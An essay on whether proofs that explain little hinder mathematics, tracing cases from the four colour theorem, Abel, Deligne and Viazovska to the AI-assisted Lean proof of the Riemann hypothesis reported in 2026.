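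In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq. After that, anyone who doubted the theorem had to doubt a small, heavily used checking program. The proof required Gonthier to replace drawings of graphs with hypermaps, which describe the same structure using only permutations. He and his colleagues later used the proof language he had developed for the project to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result in group theory. The formal proof therefore produced some reusable tools, but they are for formalising mathematics, not for understanding maps.

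### Was it worth having?

In a 1990 essay, Paul Halmos complained that it was hard to say what anyone had learned from the computer proof of the four color theorem, and he compared the computer to an oracle. He hoped that in a hundred years the theorem would be an exercise for graduate students, with a proof of a couple of pages that used the right concepts. His complaint resembles the present fear about AI, because he thought the question had been settled by machine without the right concepts being found.

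The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko had raised a different objection in 1979. Mathematicians had always supposed that a competent reader could survey a proof, meaning go through it and see that it works. Nobody could do this with Appel and Haken's proof, so anyone who accepted it had changed the meaning of "proof". Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives ordinary proofs, but later he only reports that he has checked a result, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in an argument. Tymoczko argued that an appeal to a computer has the same form, except that we have good evidence that computers are reliable. That evidence comes from experience with machines, so the theorem would rest partly on something like an experiment.

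Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, traces the idea of surveyability to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people must be able to recognise and reproduce a proof, even if it is long or difficult. Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that people survey proofs to check them, and that this does not make surveyability part of what a proof is. Formal proof strengthens Teller's side, because if the Martians had a simple program that could check all of Simon's work, they would no longer need to take his word for anything, though they still might not learn anything from it.

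William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medalist, wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over the computer proof of the four-color theorem reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof. He compared it to the experience of people new to computers, who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not really want the printout.

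Thurston's reading is too strong as history. Schmidt's error and the failed attempt by Thomas and his colleagues show that some of the doubt was about correctness, and with good reason. But if people had only wanted certainty, they should have stopped asking for a better proof after Gonthier's in 2005, and they have not. Carsten Thomassen, who helped to write the newest proof of the theorem, said in Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), "What I would like is a proof without the use of a computer."

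### Insight without proof

Thurston wrote his essay mainly to answer Jaffe and Quinn's *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), not to discuss computers. Jaffe and Quinn were worried about the reverse problem, insight without proof. Physicists such as Edward Witten were producing striking mathematics by intuition, and some mathematicians had begun to imitate them. Jaffe and Quinn compared proof to experiment in the natural sciences. In their view, proof has two purposes. It makes claims reliable, and the work of finding one often turns up new insights and unexpected facts.

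They gave examples of speculative work that had harmed its field. Henri Poincaré's 1895 paper, which founded topology, "claimed too much, proved too little", and the subject took fifteen or twenty years to develop properly. The Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation. They therefore wanted mathematicians to label speculative work and to reserve a large share of the credit for whoever supplied the proof.

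One of their examples was Thurston's own geometrization theorem, on the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, for which he had never published a full proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget that he was defending his way of working. He may still be right, but we should be careful about treating his essay as the settled view of the profession.

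He replied that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, not only how they prove theorems. He listed seven ways to think about the derivative, including as a slope, a speed and the best straight-line approximation to a curve. He wrote that the differences between them start to disappear once someone translates them into formal definitions. Naming a concept also helps people share it. The word "manifold" replaces a long passage about coordinates and determinants and makes an insight much easier to pass on, whether or not it was itself an advance. He observed that experts in a subfield can often explain a significant new proof to one another in minutes, while the paper takes hours or days to read. They could easily explain Kempe's swap and the idea of discharging in that time, but not 1,482 configurations.

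Jaffe and Quinn praised Thurston's essay in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, but complained that he had steered the discussion away from honest labelling and from the written record of proofs. Both sides had a point, because outsiders struggle to build on an insight that only a few people can confirm, and also on a certified result that comes with no insight. A formal proof found by an AI serves the first purpose Jaffe and Quinn gave for proof, reliability, better than any journal article could. Whether it serves the second, new insight, depends on who finds the proof, since they said the insights come from the act of finding it.

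In the same year, John Horgan published a cover article in Scientific American called "The Death of Proof". He argued that simulations, machine-generated proofs, probabilistic arguments and even videos were replacing traditional proofs, and that Andrew Wiles's new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might be a "splendid anachronism". The magazine received many angry letters. Two annoyed mathematicians used the name "Horgan surface" for a surface that does not exist, as a proof shows, although numerical computations had strongly suggested that it did.

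Twenty-six years later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered Horgan in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*. He listed theorems that people had proved in the meantime, including the Poincaré conjecture, and found no change that justified Horgan's title. His remark that humans were still in control is now out of date. Horgan's forecast has held up no better. He expected mathematics to become less rigorous, but the AI proofs of 2026 that come with Lean code are more rigorous than anything mathematicians wrote in 1993.

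Even a short computer proof can be hard to understand, as one of Aaronson's examples shows. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about 60 years. The proof was only half a page long, but its substitutions were so strange that no person had ever tried them.

### Packing oranges

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of it joint work with Samuel Ferguson. They reduced the problem to the ways spheres can cluster around a single sphere. This left thousands of possible patterns, and a computer had to show that each one could not lead to a denser packing.

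The spheres in a pattern can still move continuously, so checking a pattern means proving an inequality for infinitely many positions. Interval arithmetic makes this possible by calculating with ranges of numbers. Suppose we want to show that x² − x + 1 is positive whenever x is between 0 and 1. Over the whole range, x² is between 0 and 1 and −x is between −1 and 0, so the expression is between 0 and 2, which does not exclude 0. If we split the range in half, the expression is between 0.5 and 1.25 for the lower half and between 0.25 and 1.5 for the upper half, so two calculations prove the inequality for every x in the range. Hales's inequalities had several variables and needed far more splitting, and Lanford's warning about rounding did apply to them.

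The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After several years, they reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The *Annals* printed a shortened version in 2005, and another journal printed the details the next year. Aaronson had written that the *Annals* refused to publish a mixture of mathematics and code, but readers corrected him in the comments.

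Hales was not satisfied with 99 per cent, so in 2003 he started a project to formalise the whole proof, which he and more than twenty collaborators finished in August 2014. Yu and Jia report that an argument of a few hundred printed pages grew to roughly half a million lines of code, which expand to hundreds of millions of elementary steps. Nobody now has a serious reason to doubt the theorem. Preparing for the formal version also improved the human proof to some extent, because Hales reorganised it around a simpler way of dividing up space. But the proof still gives no short reason why no packing is denser than the grocers'. Maryna Viazovska found a strikingly short proof for dimension 8 in 2016, but no one has made her method work in three dimensions.

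Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 34 times as long as the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, though this comparison is rough because the two are written in different languages. More importantly, Hales and Gonthier both formalised arguments that people had already written out in prose, while Alpöge's readers have to start from the code. Anyone who wanted to know how the earlier proofs worked could read the prose and let a computer check the code.

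### What people built on the four colour proof

Discharging is now an everyday method in graph colouring. Mathematicians had used it since Wernicke's time, and Heinrich Heesch had developed it for the four colour problem in the 1960s, but Appel and Haken showed that it could settle a question that all other methods had failed to settle. *An independent computer-assisted proof of the Chen-Raspaud conjecture for k=4* (2026) is a typical recent case. It starts from a minimal counterexample, leaves a finite set of checks to a program, and describes this as the general spirit of such arguments.

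Mathematicians also found other ways to state the theorem. Louis Kauffman proved in 1990 that it is equivalent to a fact about the cross product, a way of multiplying vectors in space whose result depends on where the brackets go. For any two ways of bracketing the same product, one can replace the variables with the unit vectors i, j and k so that both give the same non-zero answer. For (a × b) × c and a × (b × c), the choice a = c = i and b = j works, since both give j. The computer proof shows that this algebraic statement is true for every length of product, but it gives no algebraic reason for it. Thomas, whose survey covers several such reformulations, still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood".

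The 1976 and 1997 proofs of the four-colour theorem guarantee that every triangulated graph contains either a reducible configuration or a short cycle that also allows the graph to be simplified. Robertson and colleagues turned this into a colouring method that finds one such configuration or cycle, simplifies the graph there, and repeats. Each round takes time proportional to the number of vertices n and shrinks the graph by only a few vertices, so the total time grows as n². For a million vertices, that is on the order of 10¹² steps.

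Inoue and colleagues proved that one can always find many such places, in proportion to n, with no two touching. Earlier proofs used reducible configurations near vertices with positive charge. The new one also uses configurations in flat regions, where the charge is zero and every vertex has six neighbours. A program can now remove all the chosen configurations at once, colour the smaller graph, and put them back. Each round removes a fixed fraction of the graph, so later rounds take less time. If each removed 1 per cent, all of them together would take only a hundred times as long as the first. This brought the time down to n log n. In October, *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) reduced it to a multiple of n, which is the best possible.

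Putting the configurations back relies on Kempe's swaps. Each configuration may need up to 25 of them before the colours around it fit, and a swap that helps one configuration can harm another. The solution is to choose a pair of colours at random and toss a coin for each chain to decide whether to swap it. Each configuration then has at least one chance in 786,432 of getting closer to a good colouring. That is enough for a proof, but the low odds make the theoretical running time enormous for graphs of any realistic size. The team then found a way to choose good swaps without randomness.

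These changes did not shorten the proof. The list of configurations went from 1,482 to 633, then to 2,822 in 2010, when John Steinberger insisted on a simpler type of reducibility, and now to 8,202. The new proof covers more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, which a program sorts into groups that it can check within a couple of hours on 256 processor cores. Inoue and colleagues included Steinberger's list in their own. They write that no human needs to look at the configurations, but they want people to read everything else, and they see the computer as a way to keep the reader's attention on the design of the argument. The part that people can read and extend has grown over fifty years. For example, the same flat regions exist in large graphs on a doughnut, where the team is now trying to prove colouring theorems.

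Halmos was wrong if he meant that the proof would lead nowhere, though he could hardly have known that in 1990. He was right that a short proof was missing, and it still is. Every correct proof so far uses a computer, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (November 2026) still described the short answer as elusive. It is also hard to give the computer much credit for what followed. Kempe, Birkhoff and Heesch supplied the concepts before 1976, and later mathematicians could extend the proof because they understood its plan. The theorem was also so famous that good mathematicians spent years on it after it was officially settled, and few of the results that AI systems now produce will attract that much attention.

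## Did earlier proofs that explained little hold mathematics back?

The four colour theorem is the best-known theorem whose proof explains little, but one case can't show what usually happens. If people usually turn such proofs into theory afterwards, the second step of the claim about AI is doubtful. The evidence from five other problems, whose first proofs appeared between 1824 and 2016, is mixed.

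### Abel's six pages

By the sixteenth century, mathematicians had formulas that solve any equation of degree 2, 3 or 4 by radicals, which means using only arithmetic and roots (square roots, cube roots and so on) on the coefficients. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no such formula exists for degree 5, but his proof had a gap and few people read it. Niels Henrik Abel published a complete six-page proof in 1824.

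The quadratic formula illustrates the idea. If x² + bx + c = 0 has roots r and s, then b = −(r + s) and c = rs, so swapping the roots changes neither coefficient. But the formula contains √(b² − 4c), which equals r − s or s − r, so the swap changes its sign. Abel showed that every radical in a formula for the quintic would likewise have to be an expression in the five roots. If the innermost radical is an m-th root, with m prime, reordering the roots in all 120 ways would give it exactly m different values. Augustin-Louis Cauchy, extending a result of Ruffini's, had proved that such an expression can't take exactly three or four values. This rules out a cube root as the innermost radical, and Abel eliminated the other possibilities by calculation.

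His theorem excludes a general formula, but it doesn't determine which particular equations are solvable by radicals. For example, x⁵ − 2 = 0 is, while x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 is not. Évariste Galois found the criterion by 1831. He considered the reorderings of an equation's roots that preserve every algebraic relation between them with rational coefficients. These reorderings form what we now call the equation's group. The equation is solvable by radicals exactly when one can shrink the group to a single element in stages, dividing its size by a prime each time and meeting a certain symmetry condition. For x⁵ − 2, the sizes are 20, 10, 5 and 1. For the general equation of degree 4, they are 24, 12, 4, 2 and 1, where the step from 12 to 4 corresponds to a cube root. For the general quintic, the size drops from 120 to 60, and no further step is possible.

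Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, uses Abel and Galois to argue that concepts matter more than theorems. He writes that Abel settled the question but his proof is now essentially forgotten, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. This is a fair judgement of what lasted, but it makes Abel's proof sound more like a dead end than it was. Abel already reasoned about reorderings of the roots, as Joseph-Louis Lagrange had done around 1770. When he died in 1829, he was working on which equations are solvable, and Galois took up the same question. The theory came within seven years because the impossibility proof left an obvious next problem and used a method close to the right one. Galois died in 1832, and his main paper was not published until 1846.

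### Plus and minus ones

The first result on the Erdős discrepancy problem was much less readable. The problem concerns sums of the terms at evenly spaced positions d, 2d, 3d, … in a sequence of +1s and −1s. The sequence's discrepancy is the largest absolute value of any such sum, and Paul Erdős conjectured in the 1930s that no infinite sequence has bounded discrepancy.

A person can show that twelve terms are enough to force a sum of 2 or −2. Suppose all the sums stay between −1 and 1, and the first term is +1. The second must be −1, or the first two add up to 2. The fourth must be +1, or positions 2 and 4 add up to −2. The third must then be −1. Continuing in this way fixes every term: + − − + − + + − − + + −. But positions 3, 6, 9 and 12 add up to −2. Starting with −1 leads to the same contradiction with the signs reversed.

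For sums of at most 2, there are far more choices. Polymath5, an online collaboration that worked on the problem in 2009 and 2010, found a sequence of 1,124 terms and doubted that a computer search could settle the question. Konev and Lisitsa (2014), in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, used a SAT solver to find a sequence of 1,160 terms and prove that none of 1,161 exists. The proof's certificate took up 13 gigabytes, about the size of Wikipedia. They noticed that the proof needs only spacings up to 358 and wondered whether that might help someone find a human proof.

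A better way of writing the problem for the solver reduced the certificate to about 850 megabytes. *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties* (2014) expresses the hope that this would make it easier to find patterns and lemmas in the proof. But the same method did not settle the next case. The paper reports a sequence of 130,000 terms with discrepancy 3, and extending it much further with the solvers was difficult.

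Tao (2015), in *The Erdős discrepancy problem*, proved the full conjecture nineteen months after the first computer proof. He started from a reduction by Polymath5 that let him consider only multiplicative sequences, in which the term at position mn is the product of the terms at m and n. The terms may now be random, and may be complex numbers of absolute value 1. In such a sequence, the sum of the terms at d, 2d, …, kd is the d-th term times the sum of the first k terms, so the spacing d doesn't affect the sum's absolute value.

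One multiplicative sequence shows why the problem is hard. Its nth term is found by dividing n by 3 until the result is no longer divisible by 3. The term is +1 if that result is one more than a multiple of 3, and −1 if it is one less. The sum of the first n terms is the number of 1s in n written in base 3. It first reaches 3 at n = 13, which is 111 in base 3, and 4 at n = 40. So the sums grow without limit, but very slowly, because the sequence closely resembles a repeating pattern. Tao proved that any sequence with bounded sums would have to resemble a pattern of this general kind, and then that the sums of all such sequences also grow without limit.

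The step that forces the imitation came from Tao's *The logarithmically averaged Chowla and Elliott conjectures for two-point correlations* (2015). The paper introduced the "entropy decrement argument", which shows that for stretches of consecutive numbers of some length, the terms of the sequence are nearly independent of which small primes divide which of the numbers, as the proof requires. If they are not nearly independent at one length, the terms in some longer stretch carry less information per term. The information per term starts at a fixed value and can't fall below zero, so it can drop only a limited number of times.

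Mathematicians soon reused this argument. *Equivalence of the logarithmically averaged Chowla and Sarnak conjectures* (2016) used it to link two conjectures about the Liouville function, which is +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. *Odd order cases of the logarithmically averaged Chowla conjecture* (2017) used it to prove infinitely many cases of one of them.

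The computer proof had almost no part in Tao's general proof. Tao lists its thresholds among his numerical examples, but his argument does not depend on them. His work was prompted by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł's breakthrough on multiplicative functions, and by a blog reader, Uwe Stroinski, who suggested that it might bear on the discrepancy problem. Tao expects the explicit bounds from his method to be very weak, so we still rely on the solver's proof to know that the limit for discrepancy 2 is 1,160.

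### The theory that Deligne went around

Pierre Deligne's proof of the last Weil conjecture is the best historical evidence that a successful proof can harm an unfinished theory. In 1949 André Weil made several conjectures about the number of solutions to polynomial equations over finite fields, the simplest of which are the integers modulo a prime. For example, y² = x³ − x has seven solutions modulo 5, and an extra "point at infinity" makes eight. This total equals 5 + 1 − (α + β), where α = −1 + 2i and β = −1 − 2i. Squaring α and β gives the count over the field with 25 elements, which is 25 + 1 − (α² + β²) = 32. Both α and β have absolute value √5, which limits how much the counts can differ from 5 + 1 and 25 + 1.

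Weil had proved this for curves. The last conjecture extends it to varieties, which are shapes of any dimension defined by polynomial equations. Over a field with q elements, the numbers that determine the count should have absolute value q^(k/2), where the whole number k depends on which part of the variety's structure they come from. Mathematicians call this the Riemann hypothesis over finite fields because of its form.

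Weil expected a proof to need methods from topology, the study of shape. According to the Abel Prize (2013) citation for Deligne, Alexander Grothendieck and his school developed ℓ-adic cohomology in this spirit. A cohomology theory assigns to each shape algebraic objects that record features such as its holes. In this theory, α and β are the eigenvalues of a map called Frobenius, the factors by which it scales vectors in certain directions.

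Grothendieck planned to prove the last conjecture using what he called the standard conjectures. They assert that certain maps between cohomology groups come from geometric objects inside varieties, and that a related way of measuring these objects is always positive. This would supply something like a notion of length. Frobenius would stretch all lengths by the same factor, just as multiplying by −1 + 2i stretches every length in the plane by √5, and the sizes of the eigenvalues would follow at once. He also wanted a theory of motives, a common source for the several cohomology theories that seem to contain the same information. *Motive Theory Hidden in Karaji-Pascal Triangle* (2026) quotes Grothendieck as calling the proof of the standard conjectures, along with another problem, "the most urgent task in algebraic geometry".

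In 1973 Deligne, Grothendieck's former student, proved the last Weil conjecture without the standard conjectures. He combined ℓ-adic cohomology with an idea from a 1939 paper by Robert Rankin on modular forms, a classical subject that Grothendieck did not know well. This gave a slightly too weak bound on each eigenvalue α, |α| ≤ q^(k/2 + 1/2). If α is an eigenvalue for a variety, then αᵐ is an eigenvalue for the product of m copies of that variety, with mk in place of k. The weak bound for the product gives |α|ᵐ ≤ q^(mk/2 + 1/2), and taking m-th roots gives |α| ≤ q^(k/2 + 1/(2m)). Letting m grow gives |α| ≤ q^(k/2), and a symmetry between eigenvalues gives the opposite inequality.

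Grothendieck had left his institute in 1970 and largely withdrawn from research. When colleagues explained the proof to him in the summer of 1973, he was excited but disappointed that it did not settle the standard conjectures. Deligne later recalled that a proof by way of motives would have interested Grothendieck much more. Klainerman retells Grothendieck's comparison of two ways to open a nut, with a hammer and chisel or by soaking it until the shell gives way. In the Simons Foundation's *Pierre Deligne*, David Mumford said that the proof "didn't make it look trivial". In 1978, Mumford and John Tate had written that Grothendieck liked to cross a valley by filling it in, and Deligne by building a suspension bridge.

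John Baez writes in his lecture notes *Motivating Motives* that the standard conjectures are still unproved and that motives "remain deeply mysterious". *Incidence equivalence, a survey* (July 2026) still listed several of the conjectures as unknown in general even over the complex numbers, where the positivity statement is a theorem. Progress has come for special families, such as those treated in *The Lefschetz standard conjectures for 4d-dimensional Kummer-type hyper-Kaehler varieties* (2025) and *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture* (2026).

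Mathematicians developed part of the theory without proving the standard conjectures. Grothendieck wanted motives to split completely into simple pieces, somewhat as whole numbers split into primes, and he called it a miracle that the standard conjectures would imply this. In 1992 Uwe Jannsen proved that one important version of motives splits this way, without assuming the conjectures. Vladimir Voevodsky later built a different theory that does much of what Grothendieck wanted.

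Some of the most recent progress came from OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-generated mathematics, which includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties with complex multiplication, an important class. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) catalogues the proof. Together with earlier theorems by James Milne, the result implies one of the standard conjectures for all abelian varieties. It also implies the Tate conjecture for all abelian varieties over finite fields, as *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* (2026) notes. OpenAI withdrew three other preprints on the Hodge conjecture because of a sign error. In *Rigidity, flexibility, and a sign error* (2026), Lekili and Sheridan traced the error and still judged the approach worth pursuing.

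Deligne's own methods led to further results. His theorem implied Ramanujan's conjecture on the coefficients of a famous modular form. In 1980 he extended it from single varieties to families of them, using a theory of "weights" that tracks the sizes of eigenvalues. Number theorists have used the resulting estimates ever since. Yitang Zhang relied on one in 2013 to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other.

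It is therefore hard to say that Deligne's shortcut held the subject back. It removed the most famous reason for proving the standard conjectures, and some people may have turned to other work as a result. But Grothendieck had left before the proof, and the main obstacle was that mathematicians had too few ways to construct the geometric objects the conjectures require. According to Deligne, Grothendieck had tried very hard to construct them and failed.

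### One function in eight dimensions

Hales's proof of the best way to pack spheres in dimension 3 needed thousands of cases. In 2016, Viazovska proved that the best packing in dimension 8 places the spheres' centres on a grid called E₈, and her proof needed one function.

Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown in 2003 how a single function could prove such a theorem. Suppose the spheres' centres form a grid, with at least a distance r between any two centres and a volume V per sphere. The proof uses a function f that is 1 at the origin and never positive at distance r or more from it. The Fourier transform of f, which rewrites f as a mixture of waves, must be 1 at the origin and never negative. By a classical identity called Poisson summation, the sum of f over the grid equals 1/V times the sum of its Fourier transform over a related grid. The sum of f is at most 1, because only the origin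 contributes a positive amount. The sum of the Fourier transform is at least 1, so V must be at least 1. No grid can therefore pack spheres of radius r/2 more tightly than one per unit of volume. Cohn and Elkies extended the argument to packings without a grid.

The hard part is finding the best f. They found one by computer for dimension 8 whose bound was within about one part in a million of the density of E₈, which strongly suggested that a perfect function existed. The argument also showed that such a function and its Fourier transform must both vanish at the distances between points of E₈, which are √2, √4, √6 and so on, though the transform need not change sign anywhere. Nobody could write down such a function for thirteen years, until Viazovska built one from modular forms. Within about a week, she and four colleagues had adapted the method to dimension 24.

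The proof depends on one function, and it might have looked ad hoc because at first it was unclear why this function existed. The same five people later found a general formula that recovers a function from its values and slopes, and those of its Fourier transform, at those special distances. In 2019 they used it to prove that the two packings also minimise energy for a large class of repelling forces. This took only three years, perhaps because the function was short enough to study.

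In dimension 3, the best bound from this method is still about 78 per cent, which is above the true density. Hales's computation did not prompt Viazovska's proof. Cohn and Elkies's computation did not prove any packing optimal, but it was useful because it showed almost exactly where to look for the concept her proof needed.

### A proof that people rewrote

The Robbins problem is the closest of the five to the situation that worries mathematicians now, because a program found the proof. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three laws are enough to define it. Under the first two, the order and grouping of "or" do not matter. Writing + for "or" and n for "not", the third is n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x. Herbert Robbins asked whether one could replace the third law with n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x, which is slightly shorter. Every Boolean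 algebra satisfies his version, but nobody could show that every system satisfying it and the first two laws is Boolean.

Steve Winker had reduced the problem to proving that every system obeying the new laws contains two elements c and d with c + d = c. McCune's program, EQP, proved this in 1996 after searching for about eight days.

People tried to explain the proof's strange substitutions. Bernd Dahn published a reorganised version in 1998. Louis Kauffman then worked through the argument in a notation of nested boxes, where a box around an expression means "not", to make the repeated patterns visible. Their versions are easier to follow, but they did not lead to a theory comparable to Galois's. Much of the later work was further computer searches for short sets of laws. There may have been no deeper concept to find, since the problem concerns one equation, and its solution shows that the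 systems satisfying that equation are ones mathematicians already understood.

### Spur or shortcut?

On the hopeful reading of these cases, mathematicians respond to a proof that explains little by looking for a better one. Many certainly want to. Klainerman and his colleagues have proved the stability of certain black holes in well over two thousand pages, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter, more conceptual proof. An older case shows what such work can achieve. In 1905 Emanuel Lasker needed 98 pages to prove a theorem about breaking up systems of polynomial equations. In 1921 Emmy Noether derived it from one simple condition that became basic to algebra, and a modern proof takes less than a page.

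Dissatisfaction with a proof was rarely enough to produce new theory, though. Galois had an open question to answer, Tao had new results from a neighbouring field, and Viazovska had a nearly perfect numerical bound. People working on the Robbins problem mainly wanted to understand a proof they already had, and they got a readable version of it but no new theory. But a settled theorem can still be a good place to develop a method. Klainerman points out that Descartes's coordinates seemed at first only to give new proofs of old theorems in geometry.

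The pessimistic reading depends mostly on Deligne's proof, which is an ambiguous case. The Weil conjectures stayed open for 24 years, and Milne (2015), in *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields*, writes that they drove much of the progress in algebraic and arithmetic geometry in the decades after Weil stated them. Deligne took his shortcut after Grothendieck's school had built ℓ-adic cohomology, which his proof relied on. If someone had proved the conjectures in 1950 by an enormous calculation, a major reason to build ℓ-adic cohomology would have disappeared. None of the five cases shows what happens when a proof that explains little arrives that early.

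These examples are also a biased sample. Historians remember Abel's proof partly because Galois's theory followed it, and most ad hoc proofs that led nowhere are forgotten. Ruffini's 500 pages would probably be forgotten too if Abel had not succeeded. Theories that nobody developed after a shortcut proof are even harder to identify, because they left no record. We therefore can't use these examples to estimate how often a proof that explains little leads to a theory.

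These proofs are also a poor match for the longest machine proofs, because mathematicians could read all but one of them. They could look for ideas in the arguments of Abel, Deligne and Viazovska, and even in EQP's. The discrepancy certificate was too long for anyone to read, and no one is known to have found a reusable idea in it.

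## Are the major AI proofs of 2026 ad hoc?

None of the best-known AI proofs of 2026 is clearly ad hoc, although it is too early to be sure about the longest one. A proof is ad hoc if its steps could not help someone prove a different theorem. Readability is a poor guide to this, because a bad write-up can hide a good idea. Length is also a poor guide, although these proofs range from less than a page to 17 million lines of code. The short Robbins proof led to no new theory, while graph theorists still use discharging, the method behind the very long proof of the four colour theorem.

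### An opaque proof

The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n. This sum is finite only when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, but the function has a standard extension to other values of s. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would limit how far the distribution of the primes can differ from the expected one.

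On 20 November Alpöge released his proof, which he found with Claude, as an archive of Lean code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the archive, counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof on four grounds. The theorem uses the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, since an altered definition could have made it trivial. Several proof checkers written by different programmers then accepted the proof, and two of these checkers have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

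None of this explains how the argument works. Alpöge released only code because he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the proof and thought a machine-generated text would be unreadable. He generated one anyway, to amuse himself, and it was more than 250,000 pages long. Its first theorem opens with the observation that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) gives 250,000 pages as the length of the proof, but Alpöge expected short arguments to follow "fairly quickly".

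The code, at least, shrank within a week. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a new version on 25 November that proves the same theorems in about 300,000 lines, or 76,000 in a compact edition. More than 98 per cent of the original length was therefore unnecessary, and both editions are shorter than the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture.

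A shorter formal proof can still be hard to understand. In the days after the announcement, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

### What the Riemann proof contains

Readers have worked out the proof's overall plan. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), separates one hard estimate from two well-understood deductions. The estimate concerns the sum of Λ(n)(y/n − 1) over all prime powers n up to some number y, where Λ(n) is the natural logarithm of the prime that n is a power of. For y = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is about 9.11. The smooth formula y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π, where γ is a constant of about 0.577, gives 9.09. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the gap between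 the sum and the formula grows roughly no faster than √y.

A zero with real part σ greater than ½ would make this gap alternate between positive and negative forever, with swings that grow about as fast as y^σ. An upper limit of about √y rules that out. The limit only has to hold on stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. (The proof actually bounds positive combinations of several such sums.) So no zeros lie to the right of the line where the real part is ½. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs each nontrivial zero on the left of that line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

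The hard part is proving the limit. Alpöge says his argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who in the 1960s found an elementary way to count solutions of equations over finite fields, the setting of the Weil conjectures. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times at every solution, as (x − 3)² vanishes twice at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes 50 times at each solution, there are at most 20 solutions.

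Finding repeated zeros involves taking derivatives, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge instead uses a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a standard construction that turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another with different symmetries. Each lift imitates one more repetition of a zero. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, which Alpöge thought would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

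If this description is accurate, the proof has a central idea that can be stated in a sentence: use repeated theta lifts in place of repeated zeros. The same argument also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, an infinite family of relatives of the zeta function. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom extended the method within ten days to similar functions for whole families of number fields, assuming that three published theorems are correct. These results are all close to the original problem, so they are only modest evidence of breadth, but a proof whose steps worked for only one theorem would not extend so quickly.

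One reason to be cautious about this account is that Alpöge admits he is not an expert in much of the mathematics involved, and that parts of his outline paraphrase a summary by Claude that "might make zero sense". Another is that the hard estimate remains the least accessible part of the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis but leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Mathematicians are interested in the proof, and hundreds attended Jack Thorne's lecture on it in Cambridge on 1 December (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). So far, however, the part that people can follow is mostly classical analysis. The other part could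 turn out to be a general theory of chained lifts, or a large number of calculations that happen to work.

The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis draws on an unusual amount of existing theory. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it uses most of the number theory of the last fifty years. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure this by sorting the files of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The steps of the Riemann proof are spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between steps join two different fields. Both figures are higher than for the other four proofs, which include Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The method is crude, since it sorts files automatically by name and content, and Zador says he is not a mathematician.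 Still, one would expect this result if the proof relies heavily on abstractions people already have.

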